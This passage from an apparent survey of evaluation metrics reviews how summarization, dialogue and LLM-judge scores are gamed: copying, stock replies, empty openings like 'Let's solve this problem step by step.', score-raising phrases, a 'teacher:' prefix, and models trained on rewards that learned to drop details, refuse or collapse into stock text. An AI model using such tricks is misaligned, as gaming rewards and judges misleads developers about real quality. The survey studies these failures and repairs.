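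Durmus and colleagues tested length and perplexity only on dialogue, comparing them with three trained metrics on three datasets. On TopicalChat, a simple combination of length and perplexity predicted human ratings of replies significantly better than any of the trained metrics. On PersonaChat, the combination came close to the best trained metric, USL-H. On DailyDialog, perplexity alone did about as well as USL-H, but USL-H's correlation with human ratings there was only 0.094.

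They also examined replies that were supposed to be based on a Wikipedia passage. Coverage and density each predicted whether people thought the passage supported the reply significantly better than a metric designed for the purpose, whose correlation was 0.373.

### Ranking systems that don't copy much

Developers mostly want to compare good systems that write their own sentences. Durmus and colleagues therefore picked the systems with an average faithfulness rating above 4.5 out of 5 and a density below 30. For every pair of systems, they checked whether each metric favored the one people had rated higher.

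| Metric | Correct, all pairs | Correct, abstractive and faithful pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5% | 26.6% |
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC, rebuilt on a newer network | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| The same, trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Across all systems, the trained metrics look useful, though neither outperforms density. Among the abstractive and faithful systems, they do worse than chance. The human ratings in this group all lie between 4.5 and 5, so some of the human ranking may be noise.

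The last row shows the result of a fix by Durmus and colleagues. They trained a network on FactCC's data with two outputs, one for whether the summary is faithful and one for its density. They reversed the training signal from the density output, which made the network's internal representation less useful for predicting density as it learned to predict faithfulness. The metric's correlation with density fell to 0.28.

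The same network without the density output was right on only 27.7% of the difficult pairs, so the gain does come from this change. But 59.2% is still not far above chance. The change also can't help with the sentence about the spokesman, because that sentence is faithful and even a perfect faithfulness metric would give it the top score.

### Separating faithfulness from copying

A developer can make a summarizer more faithful by making it copy more. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) measured how much copying alone improves faithfulness. One of their datasets was Gigaword, where a system writes a headline from the first sentence of a news story. They sorted the training examples into quarters by the coverage of the human headlines and trained one model on each quarter. Annotators then judged whether the source supported each of 200 outputs per model.

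The model trained on the least extractive quarter of the data had 50% coverage and 71.8% faithfulness, while the model trained on the most extractive quarter had 87% and 89.2%. Joining the results for all four quarters gives a curve of expected faithfulness at each level of copying. Ladhak and colleagues say a system improves "effective faithfulness" only if it lies above this curve.

The next table compares several systems with the curve. The expected values come from drawing straight lines between the four published points.

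| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Expected at this coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all examples | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
| DAE-based training | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation drops the training examples that the model finds hardest to predict, and DAE-based training skips words that DAE marks as unsupported. Both produce more faithful summaries than the ordinary model, but on the first dataset neither lies above the curve. On the second dataset, of wikiHow instructions, DAE-based training does.

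The Gigaword figures don't quite support Ladhak and colleagues' conclusion that most of the improvement from such methods comes from extra copying. Moving along the curve from the ordinary model's coverage to that of Loss Truncation would add only about 0.6 points, while Loss Truncation gained 3.8. It seems fairer to say that a developer could have done as well by choosing more extractive training examples. With 200 outputs per system, differences of a point or so may also be due to chance.

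The paper's own method, the selector, picks the least extractive of the four quarter models' outputs that a retrained FactCC classifies as faithful. It copied less than the ordinary model and was slightly more faithful. When human judgments replaced FactCC, the same kind of selection reached 98% faithfulness at a coverage of 64%. The candidates were therefore good enough, and most of the remaining error came from FactCC.

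### Training a summarizer on entailment

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used an entailment score as the reward for a summarizer. They expected that the model might learn to copy or to leave things out, so they added a penalty for moving away from the original model:

reward = (1 − α) × log(probability of entailment) + α × log(probability under the original model / probability under the trained model)

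The experiments mainly used XSum, a set of BBC articles in which each article's opening sentence is the reference summary for the rest. Only about 20% of these references follow from the remaining text, so a model trained on them learns to invent details. The table shows results for the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters. People rated 100 summaries from each version.

| Version | Entailed, by the reward model | Coverage | Density | Length (tokens) | Supported, by people | Important content, by people |
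|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 63.9% | 68.9% | 0.79 | 21.7 | 27.3% | 61.6% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 94.7% | 75.0% | 0.98 | 17.7 | 56.6% | 78.0% |
| Strong penalty (α = 0.2) | 83.2% | 72.1% | 0.91 | 20.1 | 39.0% | 70.6% |

With the weak penalty, the share of summaries that people found fully supported doubled, while copying increased only a little. If XSum has a curve like Gigaword's, the six-point increase in coverage would explain at most five points of the 29-point gain. The reward model overrated the summaries by 37 points before training and 38 points after.

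The summaries got 18% shorter with the weak penalty. To see why, Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the entailment verdict changed during training. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail. For example, one summary still reported that the police had arrested two people, but no longer said that the arrests were on suspicion of manslaughter. In 13 others, the model had replaced a detail with something vaguer, such as "returned to Earth" for "landed in Florida". The raters didn't seem to mind, since they also found the new summaries more concise and better at covering what mattered.

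A smaller model, with 220 million parameters, did exploit the reward. Even with the strong penalty, its summaries shrank to about half the length of the references. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger original model gives lower probabilities to uninformative summaries, which makes the penalty more effective.

### Penalties that replace copying with empty answers

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, found much more copying when they trained newer models on a similar reward. The models wrote long answers to questions using retrieved passages, and the reward was the share of sentences that a checker found supported. In one set of human labels, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves were unsupported, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. At those rates, a model that wrote everything itself would score 87.8%, and one that copied everything would score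 98.1%.

The table shows what Qwen3.5-9B learned on one dataset. A sentence counts as empty if the question alone supports it, as with "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song. The last column shows how often the answer contains the expected facts.

| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
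| Reward alone | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Penalty for moving away from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

The penalty for moving away from the original model prevented extra copying, and the same kind of penalty may be why Roit's summarizer copied so little. But the answers still became shorter and emptier. Penalizing copying directly was worse, because the model then refused to answer most questions.

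Pham and colleagues' fix gives credit to individual sentences instead of whole answers. A sentence earns credit only if the passages support it, the question alone doesn't, and less than half of it lies in copied runs of five or more words. Averaged over five datasets, the same model copied less after this training than before it (22%, down from 28%) and wrote longer answers. The share of its own sentences that a separate judge found unsupported fell from 4.7% to 2.9%, but two language models that compared whole answers rated the trained model's about equal to the original's. One drawback is that the trained model refused less often when the passages didn't contain an answer.

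### Raising the score without correcting anything

A program can also raise a faithfulness score by adding harmless text to a wrong summary. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) built short phrases from word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries, then added these phrases to existing summaries. They selected the examples below to illustrate the effect.

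| Metric | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

For MiniCheck, the phrase was the sentence fragment "The document discusses". For the others, it was a statement that the summary or claim agrees with the document. Adding a phrase raised scores on these metrics by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as when people corrected the summary's errors.

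For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score is almost exactly the average of the other two. This suggests that the exploit works by averaging, as with the mix of copies and random sentences in style transfer. Taking the lowest sentence score instead would leave the MiniCheck example at 0.005, but then one sentence wrongly scored as unfaithful would be enough to give a long summary a low score.

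Adding text copied from the source can also raise a summary's score. Ramprasad and Wallace had GPT-4 add the least relevant sentence of the source to summaries that contained errors. Scores on most of the metrics rose, often by at least as much as when the errors were corrected, even though the errors remained.

When GPT-4o-mini was prompted to rate consistency, the added phrases hardly changed its scores, and it scored corrected summaries higher. Its weakness was that it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When the source contained altered facts, it scored a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

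### Language-model judges and copied summaries

A language-model judge's overall preference is weak evidence of how it treats copying, because cues other than the summary text can sway it. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had language models choose between a summary from an older extractive program and one written by a language model, and varied the labels shown with them. Changing the labels substantially affected how the judges justified their choices. Cues of length and confidence shifted both the choices and the explanations, even when the summaries were identical.

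Judges also tend to favor text written by other models. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models with up to about 12 billion parameters pairs of summaries, one by a person and one by a language model. The judges rarely chose the human summary, and in most cases they preferred the machine's version more strongly when it shared fewer words with the human one. The experiment measured overlap with the human summary, not with the document, so it doesn't test whether judges favor summaries that copy from the document.

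Rating each quality separately is more promising. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) had both people and language models do this for informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness. Both groups rated current models' summaries as polished but less informative than human ones. An irrelevant extract like the sentence about the spokesman should score well on faithfulness and badly on informativeness, although none of these three studies tested one.

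### When an extract is good enough

There is a case for scoring extracts highly, because their sentences at least come from the document. A summary written in new words can contain an invented name or number that the reader has no way of noticing. Copying can also produce a decent summary. The opening sentences of a news story often work as one, and researchers still use the first three as a baseline.

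Extracts make good summaries when the reader wants evidence. A lawyer looking for a clause, a person checking why a page matches their search, or a compliance officer checking what a report said may prefer the original words. Pham and colleagues accept that ordinary faithfulness rewards are sufficient where users want quotations. Extracts can also be rewritten into a summary. In *GenerationPrograms*, extracting sentences and then rewriting them scored almost as high on MiniCheck as extracting alone (94.8 against 94.9) and produced text closer to the reference answers.

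It is weaker when the reader sees only the summary. Suppose the article about the bridge quoted the mayor promising to reopen it in March, and the next sentence reported that engineers had ruled this out. An extract containing only the promise would pass an entailment check and leave the reader with the wrong date. In such cases, a developer also needs to score whether the summary includes the important content, which faithfulness scores don't measure.

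## Dialogue: repeated context and stock replies

Some dialogue metrics score a chatbot that repeats the user's last message above a human reply, because the repetition is so closely related to the conversation. A repeated message is not a reply, though a sentence copied from a document can still serve as a summary. Stock replies such as "I don't know, what do you think?" can also score well, since they are good English and fit almost any question.

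### Why a reference rarely helps

If someone writes "I've just moved to Lisbon", a good reply might ask about their new job, recommend a restaurant or wish them luck. These replies share hardly any words, and according to *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (2021), collecting enough references to cover all the good replies is infeasible. *CausalScore* (2024) cites several studies in which reference-based metrics agreed only weakly with human ratings of dialogue.

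A reference-free dialogue metric takes as input the conversation so far, which researchers call the context. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) describes one such metric, USR, which uses a language model to measure fluency and a second model to measure how relevant the reply is to the context. *RADE* (2023) notes that such metrics combine their component scores in a weighted average.

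### How repeating the user can win

The relevance term is the one that rewards repetition. Developers usually train it to tell the real reply in a conversation from a reply taken at random from another conversation. The random reply is normally about something else, so the model learns to reward similarity to the last message, as Vasselli and Watanabe explain in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue System Metrics* (2024). A reply that copies the last message is as similar to it as possible, and can therefore score well on relevance.

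Suppose a user writes, "My train was cancelled, so I'll be late for my job interview." The table scores three replies with a formula that Vasselli and Watanabe used for everyday conversation:

score = 0.4 × content + 0.2 × grammar + 0.4 × relevance

The content term measures how interesting the reply is. The values are invented.

| Reply | Content | Grammar | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
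| "Call them now and ask if you can do it by phone." | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.78 |
| "My train was cancelled, so I'll be late for my job interview." | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| "I'm not sure, what do you think?" | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.48 |

The repeated message outscores the useful reply because its relevance score is perfect. Vasselli and Watanabe suggest that either the relevance term or the content term should penalize a reply that adds nothing new. If the repetition scored 0 on content, its overall score would fall to 0.60, below the useful reply's.

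The stock reply gets full marks for grammar whatever message it follows, but grammar has only a fifth of the weight. If the other two terms split the remaining weight equally, the stock reply outscores the useful one only when grammar has more than 80% of the weight. The success of "The weather is mild." in grammar correction shows that a metric can have such weights.

### Twenty bad replies and four evaluators

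*Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems* (Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe, 2025) presents a benchmark of four kinds of bad reply: repeated context, fixed replies, ungrammatical replies, and replies that begin with a speaker's label such as "teacher:". It tests the trained metrics DialogRPT and UniEval, along with PromptEval, which prompts a language model for scores. The data include ordinary conversations and grounded ones, where the reply should draw on a given fact.

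The labels had already affected a 2023 contest to generate teachers' replies. One team found that DialogRPT gave higher scores to replies that began with "teacher:", and adding this prefix to every reply moved the team up five places on the leaderboard.

The rates below come from the earlier study by Vasselli and Watanabe, which used 100 everyday conversations and 20 bad replies. DialogRPT consists of five models trained on Reddit data. Three predict whether a comment will attract upvotes, many replies or a long discussion, and the other two predict whether it belongs to the conversation and whether it sounds human. UniEval is a single network trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a reply. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate content, grammar, relevance and overall quality from 1 to 5, then averaged the four ratings.

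Each percentage shows how often the bad reply scored at least as high as the human reply from the same conversation, so lower is better.

| Reply | DialogRPT | UniEval | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last message, repeated | 19% | 67% | 60% | 1% |
| The last message, then the human reply | 66% | 85% | 78% | 8% |
| "I don't know" | 15% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| "I don't know, what do you think?" | 43% | 14% | 18% | 3% |
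| "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" | 49% | 12% | 19% | 3% |
| The human reply, words jumbled | 80% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| The human reply, no punctuation | 38% | 12% | 48% | 32% |
| The human reply, labelled "user:" | 100% | 7% | 75% | 67% |

UniEval and GPT-3.5 usually scored a plain repetition of the last message at least as high as a person's reply, but GPT-4 almost never did. Vasselli and Watanabe suggest that GPT-4 may be better at keeping track of who said what.

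Stock replies were a smaller problem. The eight in the study matched or beat the human reply an average of 26% of the time on DialogRPT, 7% on GPT-3.5, 6% on UniEval and 2% on GPT-4. Adding "what do you think?" to "I don't know" made the reply much more successful on every evaluator except GPT-4. The question probably helps on DialogRPT because it invites an answer, and three of DialogRPT's models learned to predict how other users respond.

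The last two rows make the GPT models look worse than they are. The replies in both rows are the human reply with a small flaw, and ratings from 1 to 5 produce many ties. Vasselli and Watanabe counted a tie as a failure because a program that picks the highest-scoring reply might pick the bad one. This rule makes sense for repetitions and stock replies, but showing a user a good reply without its full stop would do little harm.

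### Agreement with people did not predict resistance

In the same study, GPT-4 agreed most closely with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.70, followed by GPT-3.5 with 0.64. UniEval reached 0.29 in its original form and 0.49 after the researchers adapted its terms and weights to everyday conversation. DialogRPT's correlation was −0.02, so its overall score was useless for ranking ordinary replies.

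The evaluators don't keep this order in every row of the table, so closer agreement with people doesn't guarantee more resistance to bad replies. DialogRPT rejected the repeated message far more often than GPT-3.5 did, and UniEval was better than GPT-4 at penalizing labels and missing punctuation. Four evaluators are too few to estimate how closely the two qualities are related, but the results show that an evaluator can have a high correlation with human judgments and still have a serious weakness. Vasselli and colleagues also found, with their larger benchmark, that evaluators with one quality don't always have the other.

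*MAWILE* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing language-model judges, similarly reports that more accurate judges were often better at noticing when an output had become worse, but their judgments were not necessarily more stable when a change was irrelevant.

Developers can repair some of these weaknesses by training the relevance term on harder examples. *DRE* (2025) describes a collection with five suitable replies and five irrelevant ones for each conversation. The irrelevant replies borrow words from the conversation or use closely related ones. A model trained on them can't rely on shared words alone as a sign of relevance, a shortcut similar to the one that made summarization metrics follow word overlap. These replies still differ from word-for-word repetitions, so developers would probably need to add repetitions to the training data too.

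### What newer judges catch and miss

GPT-4's results suggest that language-model judges are much better than the older metrics at rejecting repeated messages and somewhat better at rejecting stock replies. But they often fail to reject fluent, on-topic replies that are unhelpful, and some accept answers with no content.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) cites an analysis in which fewer than 8% of text-generation studies that used a language-model judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

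Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025), in *MEDAL*, did run such a check for dialogue. They generated conversations in six languages between chatbots and language models playing the user. Annotators trained in linguistics marked eight kinds of fault in 600 of these conversations and rated each one from 1 to 5. The best judge, OpenAI's o3, reached a rank correlation of 0.48 with the overall ratings, and the worst, DeepSeek-V3, reached 0.28. Both figures are lower than GPT-4's 0.70 in the earlier study, but this doesn't mean that judges have become worse, because the earlier study used single replies, many of them from older systems, and their faults were probably easier to see.

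The judges came close to the annotators at detecting repetition, false facts and unintelligible text. For repetition, this is a low bar, because the annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.28 to 0.40, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The repetition category also covers chatbots that repeat themselves, not just those that repeat the user.

The judges were worst at detecting missing empathy and poor common sense. Even the top models had F1 scores below 0.4 on these faults, so they missed many real cases, raised many false alarms, or both. In one French conversation, the user had spilled coffee on a keyboard, and the chatbot recommended scooping it out with a spatula or a bread knife. A human annotator marked this as a failure of common sense. The advice is fluent and on topic, so neither a fluency term nor a relevance term would be likely to penalize it.

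Judges also have trouble detecting what a reply leaves out. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether they could identify incomplete answers from medical chatbots. The judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with GPT-5 Mini scoring highest. Clinicians would still have had to read more than 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

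A judge can do much worse if the developer shows it only the output. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares judges with and without access to the source material. On one collection, where guessing would score 0.5, the best judge without the source reached 0.587 and the worst judge with it reached 0.775. The study isn't about chatbots, but the same should hold for stock replies, since "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" is a good reply to some messages.

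### Empty answers that judges mark correct

The most detailed tests of empty answers use questions with known solutions. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, the correct answer and a response with no content, then asked whether the response was correct. The table shows how often five judges marked these responses correct on a set of factual and commonsense questions.

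| Response | LLaMA3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blank space | 76.8% | 49.7% | 9.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| "Thought process:" | 73.0% | 67.0% | 28.9% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 59.8% | 70.5% | 23.8% | 2.2% | 4.1% |

These judges had a reference and still accepted responses that contained no answer, so a reference doesn't guarantee a correct judgment if the judge doesn't use it properly. A bigger model isn't necessarily more reliable either. Over ten such responses, Qwen2.5-72B was wrong 51.4% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

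Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when a training run collapsed. They were using Qwen2.5-72B's judgments as the reward, and the model being trained had stopped solving problems and was producing only stock openings. To fix this, they took 20,000 first sentences from worked solutions, labelled them as wrong answers and added them to the training data for judge models. The resulting judges almost never accepted the empty responses, including ones not in the added examples.

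Newer judges can be far more resistant, but this varies by model. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, audited seven open judges on mathematics problems using 14 kinds of worthless answer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one kind. A judge with 1.5 billion parameters accepted some kinds on more than 60% of the problems. An even smaller judge, built specifically to check answers, accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of them.

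These rates don't carry over directly to conversation, where the judge has no correct answer to compare with and a blank reply is easier to recognize as a failure. A fixed reply written to mislead the judge is a different threat. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that such a reply could reach top scores on popular chatbot benchmarks.

### Short replies that deserve better scores

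Judges also make the opposite mistake and mark down short replies that fit. In counselling, a brief "mm-hmm" can be the best reply because it lets the client go on talking. *When Less Is More* (2026) compares how often different models gave such minimal replies with the average quality scores they received from GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Models that gave them more often tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.86. The judges' instructions are partly responsible, since they asked for comprehensiveness and professionalism, which such a short reply can hardly show.

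*What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) found the same tendency when language models rated people's answers in research interviews. Of the 40 cases examined where the model judge and human raters disagreed most, 10 involved short answers such as "mm-hmm" or "No. Not really." The judge rated most of these lower than people did.

GPT-4 may therefore have scored stock replies low because "I don't know" didn't fit the conversation, or just because the reply was short. To find out which, researchers would have to give a judge the same short reply in some conversations where it fits and others where it doesn't.

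## What the cases share and where they differ

In all seven cases, an output scored well because it met the requirements that the score measured, even though it failed another that the score left out, gave little weight to or measured badly. The table gives the main example from each task.

| Task | Terms of the score | Combination rule | Output rewarded | How the failure arose | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
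| Paraphrasing | Overlap with a reference, or similarity to the input | One term alone | Copy of the input | Trivial baseline | Extra term for new wording |
| Style transfer | Style, similarity, fluency | Geometric mean of test-set averages | Mix of copies and unrelated sentences | Deliberate construction | Multiply the terms for each sentence, then average |
| Grammar correction | Grammaticality, fluency, meaning | Weighted sum, 2% on meaning | "The weather is mild." | Deliberate construction | Average the ranks from several metrics |
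| Translation (choosing outputs) | Fit between source and translation | One term alone | Word-for-word idioms, text in the wrong language | Search, deliberate test items | Language check, second metric to measure gains |
| Translation (training) | Predicted human rating | One term alone | Padded or wrong-language text | Training | Language and length checks, word alignment |
| Summarization | Support from the document | One term alone | Copied sentences, important or not | Trivial baseline, training | Train the metric to ignore copying |
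| Dialogue | Content, grammar, relevance | Weighted average | The user's message, repeated | Deliberate construction | Harder training examples |

References alone would not have prevented these failures. The copies beat trained paraphrasers on reference-based metrics, and BLEURT, which gave a high score to the hotel review, also uses a reference.

In paraphrasing, summarization and translation, the score had no term for new wording, importance or the requested language, respectively, so developers had to add one. In style transfer and grammar correction, the score included meaning, but high scores on other terms could offset a low score for meaning, so the fix was to change how the scores were combined. The idioms differ because the score's only term, the fit between source and translation, was itself inaccurate for them.

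### Failures in ordinary use and failures built on purpose

The clearest unintended failures came from training. Examples are the hotel review, the translation model that switched languages, and the stock openings that Zhao and colleagues found when their training run collapsed. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* cites a similar case from Deriu and colleagues (2022), in which a chatbot trained on an automatic metric settled on poor replies that the metric rated highly.

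Contests have produced a few more cases, such as the "teacher:" prefix in dialogue and the Chinese detoxification entry that changed almost nothing. The prefix was a deliberate exploit, but the Chinese entry may just have come from an overly conservative program.

Researchers built the other examples deliberately, including the mix of copies and random sentences, the remark about the weather and the one-word swaps. These show what would score well on a metric, not how often a working system would produce it. Copy baselines are in between, because nobody would sell a paraphrasing program that only copies, but Mao and Lee suspected that the trained systems they studied were copying much of their input.

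A researcher ranking a few finished grammar correctors can reasonably treat a fixed sentence about the weather as a remote risk. That isn't reasonable for a developer who plans to train on the same score, because training can produce a fixed output that nobody designed, as it did with the hotel review. But training doesn't always go wrong. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues improved translation in 13 languages without checking the language of the output.

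### Four outputs under five rules

The grammar checker's four outputs for "She go to work on Monday." show how much the combination rule can affect the scores. The fluency and similarity values in the table are invented. Three of the rules are weighted sums, with a weight of 0.02, 0.5 or 0.8 on similarity and the rest on fluency. The filter gives an output its fluency score if its similarity is above 0.9, and 0 otherwise. The highest score under each rule is in bold.

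| Output | Fluency | Similarity | Weight 0.02 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.8 | Filter | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She went to work on Monday." (honest correction) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.900 | 0.910 | 0.916 | 0.900 | 0.828 |
| "She go to work on Monday." (copy) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.608 | 0.800 | 0.920 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| "She goes to work on Sunday." (changed meaning) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.950 | **0.950** | **0.950** | **0.950** | **0.903** |
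| "Thank you very much." (fixed sentence) | 1.00 | 0.30 | **0.986** | 0.650 | 0.440 | 0 | 0.300 |

With almost all the weight on fluency, "Thank you very much." scores highest, as the weather sentence did on SOME. With a weight of 0.8 on similarity, leaving the error in place scores slightly higher than correcting it. Both problems are easy to avoid, because the correction outscores both alternatives at any similarity weight between 0.14 and 0.79. It also outscores them under the filter and the product.

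The sentence about Sunday is harder to deal with. It scores higher than the honest correction on both terms, so it stays ahead under any rule in which raising a term never lowers the total, including all weighted sums, products and minimum thresholds. A maximum similarity of 0.93 would exclude it, but would also exclude honest corrections that change a single letter.

The similarity term has to change. If it gave the Sunday sentence less than 0.87 instead of 0.95, the honest correction would rank first under equal weights, the filter and the product. But the fixed sentence would still win with a weight of 0.02, and the copy would win with a weight of 0.8, so the metric needs both a sensible rule and a similarity term that responds to changes of meaning.

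### Similarity scores that barely respond to a changed fact

Many similarity terms don't respond enough. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested standard ways of deciding whether two answers to a question agree. Each average below comes from 1,000 pairs of answers.

| Pair of answers | Example | Method | Average similarity | Should be |
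|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the key fact differs | "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" | Sentence embeddings | 0.91 | low |
| Same ending, different fact | "Paris is the capital." and "Madrid is the capital." | A language model's internal representations | 0.87 | low |
| Same fact, different length | "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." | Entailment model | 0.29 | high |
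| Full sentence and a single name | "The capital of France is Paris." and "Paris" | Entailment model | 0.27 | high |

An average of 0.91 for contradictory answers would pass the 0.9 filter in the example. Hoche and colleagues trained a new embedding model on correct and incorrect answers to the same questions. It processes each answer together with its question, which shows which fact matters. Existing methods for detecting unreliable answers did better with this model in 120 of 126 settings. A grammar checker has no question to show which word matters, and any word in the sentence could be the important one.

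Training embeddings to retain facts isn't enough either. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes such embeddings and tests them on pairs of sentences in which the first either implies or contradicts the second. Training shrank the difference in cosine similarity between the two groups from 0.22 to 0.08, because it made all the pairs more similar. Part of the difficulty is that implication has a direction, while cosine similarity is the same in either order. "A person in an orange shirt reaching up" implies "A person is reaching up", but the second doesn't imply the first.

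Metrics that use embeddings are still better than those that count shared words. Shen and colleagues picked pairs of paraphrases that changed the wording by about the same amount but differed in how well they kept the meaning. The embedding metrics tracked human ratings of these pairs significantly better than word overlap.

### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model can provide a stricter similarity term by checking whether two sentences imply each other. If they do, they should mean the same thing. "She goes to work on Monday" and "She goes to work on Sunday" fail this check in both directions, although they share all but one word. *Machine Translation Evaluation using Bi-directional Entailment* (2019) proposed the check for comparing a translation with a reference.

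In *MENLI*, Chen and Eger (2022) tested metrics without references by giving each one a source sentence, a correct human translation and a machine translation with an inserted error, such as a different number or name. They put the errors in machine translations because these tend to follow the source more literally, which makes the wrong version harder to reject. The table shows how often each metric scored the correct translation higher (guessing would give 50%) and how well its scores matched human ratings of ordinary translations.

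| Reference-free metric | Correct on changes of meaning | Correct on all errors | Correlation with human ratings, by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 74.5% | 76.8% | 0.620 |
| Entailment, first model (XNLI-D) | 85.8% | 79.3% | 0.149 |
| Entailment, second model (XNLI-R) | 75.8% | 70.5% | 0.221 |

The better entailment model was clearly ahead at detecting changes of meaning but judged ordinary translations poorly. Both entailment models did badly on spelling, word order and grammar, as expected, since a misspelled sentence can still imply the correct one. Entailment therefore works better as one term in a combined score. When Chen and Eger mixed 20% entailment with 80% of an existing reference-free metric, accuracy on the inserted errors rose by about 6–7%.

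Even a perfect entailment model would reject some good rewordings. In a collection described in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022), annotators found entailment in both directions for only 64% of the pairs they had accepted as paraphrases, in one direction for 28%, and in neither for 8%. For example, "having a higher chance of getting" something doesn't imply getting it, but people may accept the two as paraphrases. The low scores for "It is Paris." suggest that real models reject more. Learner English may cause further errors, because these models mostly learn from well-formed sentences.

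Park and Zubiaga (2026), in *BiCon-Gate*, use the check to decide whether to accept a rewrite. Their system replaces pronouns and tidies informal claims from conversations before fact-checking them. Each rewrite gets the score

gate = 0.4 × e + 0.2 × cosine + 0.4 × (1 − c)

where e is the lower of the entailment probabilities in the two directions and c is the higher of the two contradiction probabilities. The cosine has the lowest weight because it can stay high after a subtle change of meaning. If the Sunday sentence had an e of 0.05, a c of 0.90 and a cosine of 0.95, its gate score would be only 0.25. Park and Zubiaga require at least 0.50 when searching for evidence and 0.70 when checking the claim.

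If a rewrite fails the gate, the system uses the original claim. The gate made almost no difference to the search for evidence, where recall was 55.5% with every rewrite accepted and 55.6% with the gate, but the paper also reports gains in fact-checking. Falling back on the original is sensible when the original is usable, but a grammar checker that did this would return the user's mistake.

Two-way entailment, used as a scoring term, shares the weakness of other similarity measures, since a copy passes perfectly because a sentence always implies itself. Which direction to check depends on the task. Paraphrases, corrections and translations should pass both ways, but a summary leaves things out, so only the document has to imply the summary. In dialogue the check would do harm by favoring a repetition of the user's message over a good reply, which usually doesn't follow from the message.

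### What the repairs leave open

The next table shows which of the three bad outputs each repair is likely to catch.

| Repair | Copy | Fixed sentence | Changed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy penalty | yes | no | no |
| Language and length checks | in translation | rarely | no |
| Product for each sentence | if another term is low | yes | no |
| Several metrics together | if most of them do | if most of them do | if most of them do |
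| Entailment in both directions | no | yes | usually |
| Trivial baselines in the results | yes | yes | only if they include altered facts |

Copy penalties suit tasks in which copying is always wrong, such as paraphrasing. In grammar correction, many inputs contain no errors and should be copied unchanged, so a copy penalty lowers the score of correct outputs. PEGRL's rule against unchanged drafts had the same drawback in translation. Copy penalties also encourage drift if they keep rewarding new wording after the meaning has changed.

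Language and length checks take little compute, but they can't detect invented facts. Language identification is also least reliable for the languages with the least text, the same languages for which developers most need reference-free training.

**Multiplying the scores for each sentence** prevents a program from scoring well by combining good style on one sentence with good similarity on another. It also compounds the errors in the separate scores. In Krishna and colleagues' experiment, the human rewrites scored 100 on similarity because they were also the references. Their product was only 83.8 on the formality task and 70.5 on the Shakespeare task, because the classifiers rejected some of them for style or grammar. A good program can therefore lose points for sentences that people would accept.

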